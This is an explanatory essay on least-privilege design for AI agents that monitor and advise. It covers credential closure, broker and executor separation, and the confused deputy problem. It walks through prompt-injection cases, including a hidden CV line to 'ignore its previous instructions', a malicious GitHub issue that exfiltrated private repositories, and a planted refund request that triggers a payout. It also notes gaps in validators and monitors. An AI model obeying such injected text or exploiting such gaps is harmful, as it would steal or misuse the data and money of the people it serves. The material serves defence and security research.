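# Least privilege for AI agents that monitor and advise: which credentials and execution interfaces to withhold, and what it costs

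## What a monitoring and advisory agent is, and what it can be given

A monitoring and advisory agent is an AI system that watches another system, works out what seems to be wrong with it, and recommends what to do. It reads logs, alerts, transactions or instrument data. Many of these agents pair a large language model (LLM) with search tools so the model can choose which records to look at next. The agent sends its recommendation to a person or another program and does not make any changes itself.

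That describes the agent's job but not what its accounts permit. An agent that only makes recommendations can still run under an account with permission to delete a database, and whoever sets it up has to decide whether to allow that.

### Three settings

Companies that run online services collect telemetry: logs, metrics, alerts, and traces that follow one request from service to service. When something breaks, an on-call engineer has to search this telemetry for the cause. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent would take over part of the search. Suppose a service becomes slower than its agreed target just after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves the recent changes and the name of the team that owns the service, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy such as switching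 off the new feature. Any change must then pass policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, with triggers for undoing it.

In their survey, Bilal and colleagues place such agents on a ladder. Read-only assistants are at the bottom, followed by systems that suggest hypotheses, systems that draft configuration changes, and, at the top, a controller that submits changes and checks the results on its own. They also divide write authority into proposing and executing, so an agent may be allowed to draft a change but not apply it. Advisory agents belong on the lower rungs, where the survey found comparatively strong evidence. The evidence is much less complete for agents that come closer to changing a configuration themselves.

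In a security operations centre, analysts review an organisation's security alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. The first analyst to see an alert either dismisses it or escalates it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this first step. The agent is given a single alert, four operations for searching and summarising security records, and a lookup that matches identifiers to machines. It must finish with a verdict (escalate or dismiss) and a justification.

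None of those tools can alter a machine, but the agent's verdict still matters because a closed alert may get no further review. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common agent designs on a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. Each design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. All five ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers' own design, which passes each proposed verdict to a separate challenger and judge, dismissed 3.1% on the same model. An agent with read-only access can therefore still do harm by persuading people that there is nothing to investigate.

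Some organisations already use LLMs this way. In the interviews behind *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees described an LLM application that triages "impossible traveler" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Interviewees disagreed about letting software act on alerts: one thought it too risky, while another thought delay was riskier, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. In a prototype from *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the agent cannot take such action because a layer around it permits only read actions. The layer also logs every decision. In a test on six synthetic alerts, too few to establish much, the agent caught every real threat, while a set of fixed rules caught three quarters of them.

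The stakes are higher with digital assets, because programs known as smart contracts hold and move money on a shared ledger, the blockchain. OpenZeppelin, a company that makes security tools for these contracts, recommends monitoring every call to a privileged function (such as pausing a contract or transferring its ownership), price feeds that deviate beyond a set threshold, unusual flows of assets, and every signing by a wallet that requires several signatures. An LLM can turn such signals into advice. In *DeFiScreener* (2026), a tool that screens transactions for attacks, a model writes the analyst a report with a reconstruction of the attack and suggestions for limiting the harm.

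*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts the possible roles into read-only analytics, simulating and preparing transactions, executing under delegated authority, signing autonomously, and working in groups of agents. Only the first two are clearly advisory. The distinction matters more here than in the other settings because whoever has a blockchain private key controls the assets, and nobody can reverse a finalised transaction. The key to an ordinary web service usually covers a limited set of actions, and its owner can revoke it.

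### One alert, from telemetry to repair

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, which handles cloud operations, describes a small incident. An app has an invalid connection string, the setting that tells it how to reach its storage. A junior engineer asks the agent for a fix, and an administrator has to approve the plan. *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, a Microsoft training exercise, covers much the same sequence, from detection through approval to a final check.

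The policy component is the part of the system, usually the language model, that decides what to recommend. The executor is the separate program or person that carries out an approved action and holds the credentials for it. The right-hand column below lists the minimum that each step needs to work, which can be much less than a real product grants.

| Step | What happens | What the step needs to hold |
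|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The app sends logs and metrics to a store | Permission to add records |
| Diagnosis, by the policy component | The agent finds the invalid connection string | Permission to read logs, metrics and the relevant settings |
| Recommendation | The agent drafts a plan: correct the setting, restart the app | Permission to post the plan where an administrator will see it |
| Approval | An administrator reviews the plan | Authority to approve, which the junior engineer lacks |
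| Execution, by the executor | The setting changes and the app restarts | Permission to change that app's settings and restart it |
| Check | Someone confirms that the app works | Permission to read, again |

Even the second row requires a decision, because a connection string often contains the key to the storage account. Permission to read the setting can therefore give the agent the key.

In the documented case, one identity serves as both adviser and executor. The agent reads and diagnoses with a role that also lets it modify the app, and it applies the plan itself after approval. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes the same arrangement for another incident, in which the agent drafts a plan but cannot execute it until an administrator approves. The change has to wait for approval, but the agent holds the credential that could make it the whole time. Whether the adviser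 and executor should hold separate credentials is a separate design question.

The names of permission levels are a poor guide to what they allow. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels, Reader and Privileged. Both include a role called Monitoring Contributor, which covers the customer's whole subscription and lets its holder close alerts and change monitoring settings. A Reader-level agent can therefore alter part of the alerting system. When it lacks permission for an action, it can also ask to borrow an administrator's, and in a deep investigation it uses the borrowed token for every operation in that task.

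### Credentials, tools and execution paths

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as a token, a private key, or the password an agent uses to log in and count failed payments. Credentials that authenticate calls to a service are called API secrets (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that credentials tend to blur. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines whether that particular request is allowed. An agent can therefore present a valid token and still not be allowed to do what it asks.

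A tool is a function that the host program lets the model call. The model produces a structured request, and the program runs it and returns the result. A typical tool for an advisory agent fetches a machine's alerts from the last hour. Surapani and colleagues count both reading and writing as tool use, and want a check on both. Unlike the alert-fetching tool, a generic tool interface, such as a command-line shell or a code interpreter, accepts arbitrary commands, so an administrator can tell very little from its name about what the agent will do with it.

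An execution path is any route by which an agent's output ends up as a change in the world. It need not pass through a credential that the agent holds. OpenZeppelin's *Pause Guardian* is a guide that describes an example with no language model. One component watches a token contract. A large transfer automatically starts a script, which pauses the contract by sending a transaction through a relayer, a service that submits transactions. The watching component submits no transactions itself, but its alert is enough to pause the contract. OpenZeppelin (2025) is phasing out Defender, the product the guide was written for, so the guide is now mainly of historical interest. The replacements in OpenZeppelin's *Open Source Tools* are two programs, a Monitor that sends notifications and a Relayer that submits transactions, and the user decides whether to connect them.

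### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle for deciding among all these grants: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage an accident or error can cause. A second was to leave fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but cannot print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

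Two related principles from Saltzer and Schroeder apply directly to agents. Access should be denied by default, so that someone has to justify each permission. Where feasible, a lock should need two keys with different holders, so that a single deception is not enough to open it. They saw a violation of any of their principles as a symptom of potential trouble that deserves careful review, though the review may conclude that the trouble is unimportant.

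The current statement of the principle for AI agents, from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, calls for an agent's capabilities to be "scoped to the minimum necessary for its current task and context", with a scope that adjusts as the task evolves. Wider access should require explicit authorisation, and the agent should not inherit it from broad permissions assigned at deployment. An agent that needed refund records to explain Friday's incident should not have access to them on Monday, when it is looking into a slow web page. The people who run the agent have more to do under this version than under the 1975 one, because someone or something has to notice that the task has changed.

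Least privilege limits what a program can do, but it does not ensure that the program uses its privileges for the right party. This is known as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

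The compiler ran with authority from both the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which authority it was using. In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone else granted the permission. In the same way, giving an existing agent one more credential may make previously safe behaviour unsafe.

Prompt injection makes a deputy of this kind much easier to confuse. An attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. David C argues that older injection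 attacks can be properly fixed because databases can keep commands and data apart, whereas an LLM only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls any tools the model can call. Advisory agents are exposed because outsiders can often write into the material they read. For example, a log of failed logins may contain usernames that strangers typed.

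### A payments company and a hurried team

An invented company that processes payments serves as an example. Its programs run on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that starts, stops and restarts programs. The company has a customer database and moves card payments through an outside provider's API. It also keeps a treasury wallet on a blockchain, which needs two of three signatures before any money leaves. Each signer holds a signing share, one part of a divided cryptographic key.

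The company wants an agent to watch all of this, especially at night. It should notice a rise in failed payments, slow database queries, odd refunds or unexpected wallet activity, and tell the engineer on call or the finance team what it thinks is happening. Nobody has asked it to fix anything. The team has a week to get it running, and someone already has credentials that would give the agent most of the access it might need.

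| Part of the system | What the team might grant | The reason at the time | What the grant also allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster | An administrator key, which can change configuration, permissions and data without further approval | No one is sure which logs it will need | Deleting or replacing any program in the cluster |
| Customer database | The payment application's own login, with raw SQL (the database's command language) | The login exists and works | Copying or altering customer records |
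| Payment provider | The live API secret | The same secret fetches the reports | Issuing refunds and, with some providers, payouts |
| Treasury wallet | One of the three signing shares | A signer is often unreachable at night | Signing any transfer, together with one other holder |
| Engineers' machines | A shell and an open HTTP client, which can send web requests to any address | It saves building a tool for each question | Running any command the account permits, and sending data out |
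| Alerting system | The right to close and mute alerts | Duplicates wake people up | Hiding a real alert from the engineer on call |

None of these reasons is foolish, and several describe a real need, but the list understates what the agent can do because one credential can give access to others. An administrator key to a cluster can usually read the secrets that Kubernetes stores for the programs it runs, and in many companies those include the database login and the provider's API secret. A team that grants only the first row may therefore, in effect, grant the second and third as well. An agent's effective authority accounts for this by including everything it can bring about with the credentials it holds and those it can reach through them. If the finance team also keeps a signing share in the cluster for automatic payouts, an agent with the administrator key and a share of its own can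 reach two of the three shares, which is enough to sign for the treasury without a human.

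## Why the part that advises should be separate from the part that acts

An agent that can sign treasury transactions has far more power than it needs to report unusual wallet activity. The company should take that power away because outsiders can write some of what the agent's model reads, and nobody knows how to train or filter a model so that it ignores every instruction they hide there. The company should therefore assume that an attacker will one day choose what the agent tries to do. The damage will then depend on what the agent can access, which the company can control.

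Training and filters can fail against attackers who adapt to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attackers got past all twelve defences they tried, although the reported attack success rate for most of them had been near zero. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that even if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, that is not enough, because an attacker can search for the remaining 1%.

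Some results weaken the case for separation. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) first tried a set of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and all three refused every harmful request, even with no safety instructions in the prompt. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied in a brief manual test. But the attacks were prepared in advance, and a model that refuses them may still comply if an attacker keeps adjusting the wording. Training makes successful injections rarer, but separation is still useful because it limits the damage when one succeeds.

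### The precedent in OpenSSH

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer remotely, so its server must read data from strangers before verifying who they are. The server used to do this with superuser privileges, which give full control of the machine, so a single programming error could give a stranger that control. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child handles the network traffic, and a privileged parent, called the monitor, performs a short list of operations when the child requests them.

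For example, the child needs a signature made with the server's private key to prove the server's identity. It sends the monitor a value to sign and gets the signature back, but no request returns the key itself. The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it shuts down if the child sends a request not allowed at that stage.

After the split, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privilege. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Provos and colleagues examined five known security bugs and concluded that separation would have contained all of them, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They also estimated that two thirds of future bugs would be similarly harmless, but this estimate is rougher because it assumes that errors are spread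 evenly through the code. They warned that an attacker who controls the child can still attack the monitor through the requests it accepts.

In an advisory system, the policy component corresponds to the child and the executor to the monitor. The comparison is weakest at the interface between them. A login server needs a few fixed kinds of request, which the monitor can check against a table, but an agent may propose almost anything, so somebody has to decide which proposals are acceptable.

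### Two designs for agents

Fokou's Parallax directly applies the OpenSSH design. The language model runs in an agent process that cannot access files or a command shell and can connect only to the model provider and the engine, a separate process that runs the tools. Inside the engine, a validator called Shield checks each proposed action before it runs. Shield starts with fixed rules, then uses pattern matching and a small trained classifier, then a second language model, and finally a person. Most actions do not need all four. If a check crashes or times out, Shield blocks the action.

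To test this boundary, Fokou bypassed the agent's model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to Shield, as if an attacker already had complete control of the agent. The test also included 50 legitimate actions.

| Shield setting | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

One of the three harmful actions that got through was a command that lists environment variables, which Shield's language model classified as a harmless read. Programs often keep passwords and API secrets in those variables, so this kind of mistake matters for a monitoring agent.

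The test is a good way to examine the boundary, but the scores probably overstate the boundary's effectiveness. Early runs exposed gaps, and Fokou added rules and 17 attack patterns before the runs in the table, so the figures measure how well Shield handles attacks its author had already seen. The second language model also accounted for about a quarter of the blocked attacks, so part of the protection comes from the kind of component the design treats as untrustworthy.

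Redpanda, a data infrastructure company, divides the work further. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which three agents manage investment portfolios. A Signal Agent searches outside research for market news. A Decision Agent reads the news and the client's positions, then recommends a trade with an estimated value. An Execution Agent submits orders to the broker. Each agent has its own credential for the message channels that connect them. The Signal Agent, which reads the most outside text, can publish news but cannot read or write orders. The Execution Agent can receive orders but cannot approve them.

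Orders above a set value need a person's approval, but the platform compares that threshold with the Decision Agent's own estimate of the order's value. Unless something recalculates the value from the order itself, an agent that reports a large trade as a small one would seem to avoid approval. Akidau and colleagues claim that the agent cannot do this, because the platform applies the threshold after the agent has finished. The demonstration comes from the vendor, and the description contains no measurements that would show whether the claim is true.

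The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the general form of these designs, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that a grant covers the request, and performs the matching operation itself.

### Effective authority as a closure

Separate processes achieve little if the advising process can get hold of the executor's credentials. To find out whether it can, the team has to calculate the agent's effective authority. The calculation starts with the credentials the agent holds and adds to them in rounds:

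C₀ = the credentials the agent holds

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ, plus every credential that a holder of Cₙ can read, create or assume

An agent might read a credential by finding a password in a file, or create one by issuing a new access token. It assumes a credential when it takes on another account's role, as Microsoft's Azure agent does when it borrows an administrator's token. The rounds continue until no new credentials appear. The final set is the closure, and the agent's effective authority is everything its credentials permit, either alone or in combination, as with two signing shares.

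Suppose the payments team gives the agent a read-only role instead of the administrator key. The role covers everything in the Kubernetes cluster, including stored secrets, because someone thought the agent might need to check configuration. The closure then grows as follows.

| Round | What the agent can now use | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The read-only cluster role | The team granted it |
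| 1 | The payment application's database login, the provider's API secret and the nightly backup job's token | The cluster stores all three as secrets, which the role can read |
| 2 | The database administrator's password | The backup token opens the backup store, where an old configuration file contains the password |

The password also lets its holder create new database logins, but these give no access beyond what the password already gives, so the search can stop. The agent can take over the database, even though the team never gave it an administrator's password and its list of grants would show only a read-only role. A credential is withheld only if it lies outside the closure, the set of everything the agent can reach from what it was granted.

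The calculation also shows which permission to remove. Deleting the old configuration file would remove the password but leave everything from round 1, while removing permission to read secrets would remove both. Even if the agent has no tool that can connect to the database, the team should still count the password as reachable, because the agent could copy it into a report or someone could add the tool later.

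The closure can grow without any change to the agent. If an engineer stores a new secret in the cluster, an agent with the read-only role can use it from that day. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in a similar way, through a permission that someone else granted later. Delegation between agents can also enlarge the closure. Surapani and colleagues point out that when one agent hands a subtask to another, it often passes on its authority without narrowing it, so an agent asked only to summarise may inherit permission to write.

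*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) contains the closest published construction. It builds a set step by step from registered conversions of one authority into another, limits what each conversion can yield, and requires a separate check on the total. Elsewhere, "effective authority" often has a narrower meaning. In *Agent-ZTA* (2026), it is the part of an agent's delegated authority that the agent may use at a given moment. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it can never exceed what the responsible person or organisation declared. The reason to calculate a closure is that it can be far larger than anyone intended.

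### Where separation fails

If the closure is small, an attacker who controls the policy component can do little directly, but can still try to get the executor or a person to act.

An executor that runs whatever an agent sends it gives the agent all of the executor's authority. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes an executor that checks each action first. A fixed program ignores the model's description of the action and classifies it by whether the tool is declared to move money, commit an outside party, or overwrite something that nobody can restore. The program then prices the risk and executes the action only if the price fits the remaining budget. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action, such as previewing a database change or drafting a large refund for a person to sign.

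Chen tested this with three models proposing changes to a live database. Chen reports that the program prevented any loss at a low budget, but a low budget also makes the program refuse much of what the models propose. Small payments need separate attention because refunds below a fixed cap run directly, and the cap alone would not stop a long series of them.

A validator can also make the wrong decision. Shield's second language model receives only the proposed action, not the conversation that led to it. This makes the model harder to manipulate, but it then lacks the context to determine whether deleting a temporary file is part of the job. Shield also checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so a compromised agent could write a harmful script in one step and run it in the next. Human validators leave similar gaps through haste and misplaced trust.

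Finally, a recommendation can itself cause harm. Fokou excludes the case where an agent persuades its user to take a harmful action, because Shield has no tool call to inspect. Persuasion is the main way left for an advisory agent to cause harm. A line planted in a log could lead the payments agent to advise the finance team to "confirm" the provider's API secret on a fake web page. It could also lead the agent to dismiss a real alert, the failure that Tsegai and colleagues measured in security triage. Removing more credentials prevents neither, though it does stop the agent from acting on its own bad advice.

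### What Dongol proved about revoking tools

A monitor can also take tools away during a task. Dongol studied this with proofs checked by Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step. In his model, a trusted planner fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. The language model then handles steps such as summarising an email, and a trusted monitor allows or refuses each call.

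Dongol's security standard compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. If two runs differ only in the user's secrets, and the attacker sends the same content in both but sees different results, the agent has leaked something about those secrets. The agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent could also have revealed the difference between the secrets, perhaps in reply to a different message. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks when its user is free can meet this standard, but it fails if an injected instruction makes it send a password reset code that its plan would never have it send.

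In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email. The email tells it to fetch a web address with the account number in it. Fetching that address would send the number to the attacker, but the monitor can prevent this by revoking the agent's web-fetching tool when the agent reads the email.

The main theorem generalises this to any plan. The agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection can call. The timing is critical, because an agent that reads the email, then locks the sending tool, and only then reads a secret can still leak. An injected instruction may take effect before the lock and send private data from an earlier session.

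The result depends on assumptions that a real monitoring agent could easily break.

| Assumption | How a monitoring agent might break it |
|---|---|
| A trusted planner fixes the plan before any untrusted read | The model chooses each query after seeing the last result |
| Each injection causes a single tool call | Injected text makes the agent run a whole program |
| The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance | The model decides whether to obey after seeing a secret or a refusal |
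| The monitor handles every tool call and untrusted read | The agent has a browser that the monitor does not control |
| The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not refusals or timing | Refusals appear in an error message or a public log |

Many agents in this field don't fit the first row, since searching telemetry usually means choosing each query based on the last answer. The theorem in Dongol also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that makes an agent do damage without revealing anything.

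An advisory agent starts work by reading logs, so revoking its outward-facing tools at the first untrusted read is almost the same as never granting them. But the agent still needs a tool to post its recommendation afterwards, and the theorem does not cover a tool that stays available to injected instructions. The theorem also does not show that the agent remains useful. A monitor that refuses every call would count as secure, so Dongol advises testing separately whether the agent can complete its task.

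Dongol's results on approval also apply to the executor. If a user approves the use of a tool in general, an injected call can use that approval first and send private data. If the user instead approves the exact call, including its contents, only that message can be sent. An attacker who can observe timing may still learn something, but this leak is much smaller.

### Can anyone know in advance what an agent will need?

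Christodorescu and colleagues describe a problem with any fixed set of permissions. A phone app does a known set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against its code. A general-purpose agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may need different permissions. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able only to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, but its memory now contains text from the page, some of which may be hostile. Clearing the memory before setting new permissions is safe but throws away useful work. They regard keeping the memory securely as an open research problem.

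The objection is strong against fixed permissions for general-purpose agents. An advisory role is narrower, so the team can decide most of its write permissions before any task arrives. The payments agent may investigate failed cards one day and slow queries the next, but it only has to write recommendations. The team can therefore rule out refunds, restarts and signatures without predicting specific incidents.

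Read access is harder to decide in advance, so the objection still applies to it. The team did not know which logs the agent would need, and a new kind of failure may require records that nobody thought to include. But broad read access also made it possible to reach the database administrator's password. The team can start with a fixed set of logs and metrics that contain no secrets, and have the agent ask when it needs more. Some investigations will then have to wait for an answer.

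## Which credentials to withhold

Once the payments team has worked out the agent's effective authority, it has to decide which credentials to take away. Five questions are enough for most of them:

1. Does detection need this credential?
2. What is the worst thing an attacker who steers the agent could do with it in one use?
3. Could anyone undo that?
4. Which further credentials would it let the agent reach?
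5. Would a narrower credential do the job?

The team should withhold any credential that detection does not need, however harmless it looks. If detection needs only part of what a credential allows, the team should grant a narrower one that covers just that part. The decision is harder when detection needs the access and no narrower credential exists. The team then has to weigh the worst that could be done with the credential, and whether anyone could undo it, before deciding whether to let the agent hold it, have another program use it on the agent's behalf, or give up that kind of detection.

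Undoing the use of a credential means reversing its effect. Cancelling the payment provider's API secret prevents further fraudulent payouts but does not recover money already sent.

### The test applied to the payments company

| Credential | Does detection need it? | Worst single use | Can anyone undo it? | What else it gives access to | Narrower substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator key | No, only logs and metrics | Deleting the payment programs and their data | Partly, from backups | The database login, the provider's API secret and other stored secrets | Read access to named logs and metrics |
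| Permission to grant roles | No | Making itself an administrator | The role, yes; what the agent did with it, perhaps not | Everything the granted roles allow | Read access to the list of who holds which role |
| Payment provider's live API secret | Only to fetch reports | A large payout to an attacker | Often not | Usually nothing, unless it can issue new keys | A read-only reporting key |
| Signing share | No, since anyone can read a public blockchain | Completing a fraudulent transfer with one other share | No | Nothing by itself | The wallet's public address |
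| Write access to alert rules and logs | No | Switching off the alert for an attack in progress | The rule, yes; the missed warning, no | Nothing directly, but it hides the use of other credentials | Permission to comment and to propose rule changes |
| Read access to stored secrets | No | Copying the database password into a report | Only by replacing every secret it read | Everything those secrets open | A list of secret names and expiry dates that another program produces |
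| Read access to personal data | Sometimes, to link records | Sending out the customer database | No | Any passwords that customers typed into notes | Counts, masked fields and a fixed code in place of each name |

The main drawback of the substitutes is the time they take. Somebody has to choose the logs, create the reporting key and build the masked view of the database, and the agent will sometimes have to ask an engineer for a record it cannot open.

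Lending the agent the payment application's database login would save some of that work, but the team could not then cut off the agent without also stopping payments. It would also have the same faults as lending the agent a person's login, which Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. The agent would inherit all the access of the person or program whose login it used, and nobody could tell the two apart in the logs.

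Even a credential that detection needs can grant too much access. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, followed its instructions, opened the user's private repositories and published their contents. A single token covered every repository the user could access. A token limited to the public repository would have let the agent read the issue but not open the private repositories.

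Detection gives a stronger reason to grant access to personal data than to anything else in the table. To notice that one customer has requested nine refunds this week, the agent has to link the requests, but a fixed code for each customer is enough for that. An engineer who needs the name can look it up. Thakker's test for this kind of access is whether a single agent combines private data, content from people the company does not control, and a way to send data out. If it does, one ticket containing malicious instructions can be enough to move data out of the company. The payments agent has to read outsiders' text, because refund requests contain it, and it has to send its reports somewhere, so private data is the easiest of the three for the team to remove.

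### Write access to the monitoring system

The right to close and mute alerts would let a steered agent hide the misuse of every other credential, including ones the agent does not hold. The request seems the mildest on the team's list, and duplicate alerts do wake people up, but an attacker who has already stolen the provider's API secret by another route would need only to have the agent mute the payout alert. Restoring the alert rule takes an engineer a minute, but it does not recover the hours lost while the rule was off.

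Instead of muting duplicates, the agent can note that two alerts look alike and leave both open, or propose a new grouping rule for an engineer to apply. If the team lets the agent mute alerts, the alerting system should end each mute after, say, half an hour and refuse any mute on payouts or the treasury wallet. Some duplicates will still wake people. Even small write permissions need checking. Thakker would let an agent that sorts support tickets change only their routing and labels, which is a sensible limit for tickets, but in an alerting system a label such as "low priority" may keep an alert from reaching the engineer's phone.

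The agent should also be unable to edit the record of its own actions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway program that runs on a separate machine, allows or refuses each of the agent's tool calls, and logs every decision. Each log entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. In a live test, the gateway blocked a model's attempt to delete the audit log. Someone with full control of the log's database could still alter entries and recompute all the hashes, and the company would notice only if it had stored a recent hash somewhere else.

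Ganesan proposes a similar record, signed by a program outside the agent. The program also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so a missing signal reveals that someone has stopped the program. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. Both designs make tampering visible but do not prevent it.

The rules that limit the agent need the same protection. Thakker's policy forbids an agent from changing its own policy or configuration, and Kodathala keeps the rules on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Write access also slows recovery from an attack. Thakker points out that an attacker may have made the agent leave an instruction in its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, where the next session will pick it up. Cancelling the agent's credentials does not remove that instruction, so someone has to clean everything the agent could write to.

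### Three places to keep an API secret

Suppose the agent needs the payment provider's reports, and the only credential that can fetch them can also send money. The company then has to decide where to keep that credential.

The worst place for a secret is the model's context, the text the model works from. A secret gets there when someone pastes it into a prompt or a tool's description. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where copies can then end up. A steered model can also repeat the secret in any text it produces, including its recommendation to the finance team.

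More often, the secret is kept in the agent's process, in an environment variable or a configuration file. The model does not see it unless something puts it into the context, but the program that runs the model's tools can read it, and so can other software on the machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in workspace files, and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Ganesan also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using the AI tools installed there to help search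 for them.

A credential broker lets an agent use a secret without holding it. The agent sends a request without the secret, and the broker checks it, adds the secret, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. In *Caging the Agents*, the broker runs in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but cannot copy the secret and use it elsewhere.

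*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared a broker with two set-ups that gave the agent the secret directly. When a prompt tried to extract a web API key, the direct set-ups exposed it in every trial and the broker in none. The trials used fixed prompts and scripted runs, so they show that direct access can expose a key, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent would reveal one in ordinary use. None of the set-ups leaked a key for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command. These delays are too small to be a reason to avoid a broker, but someone still has to build it, write its rules and keep it running.

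### The September 2026 vault experiment

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and four colleagues, all employees of Corvic AI, tested their employer's commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault. The code that an agent runs receives only the name of a connector, a stored record that links one outside service to its secret. When the code sends a request to that service's address, the vault adds the secret after the request leaves the code.

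They ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, a closed environment for running code. One used a connector to FRED, a source of economic data, and the other a connector to GitHub. Each experiment used a fixed set of probes, and they wrote down the expected results beforehand. Some probes searched for the secret in environment variables, in 12 files where credentials often sit, and in requests the code had prepared. Others sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to check whether the vault attached the secret to requests for the wrong address. Two tried to obtain credentials from the cloud provider's internal addresses. A sandbox with no network connection would have passed all of these, so in the GitHub experiment they also made a call that needed a valid secret, and it succeeded.

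All 16 probes, covering seven kinds of control, gave the expected result, but one connector did not work. The vault put the FRED key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key, and Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the security probes. An advisory agent with the same fault would have lost a data source, and the team might not have noticed until an incident.

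Sixteen probes can show that the vault worked as designed in those cases, but not how often it would fail. The probes also left out harder tests, such as a prompt injection benchmark or a redirect, in which an approved website passes the request on to another address. Kenney and colleagues did not check how the vault encrypts secrets or whether its audit log is complete. They used their own judgement to rate eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale that runs up to 25. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the risk from prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The risk from a connector with more permission than it needs fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault does not change what the secret allows.

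### How a broker becomes a confused deputy

Suppose the payments agent reaches the provider through a broker that attaches the live API secret to anything the agent sends. A customer hides an instruction in a refund request, and the agent reads it and requests a payout instead of a report. The broker attaches the secret, and the provider accepts the request and sends the money, although the agent never receives the secret. Thakker calls such a broker "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Like Hardy's compiler, it uses its own authority for a purpose that someone else chose.

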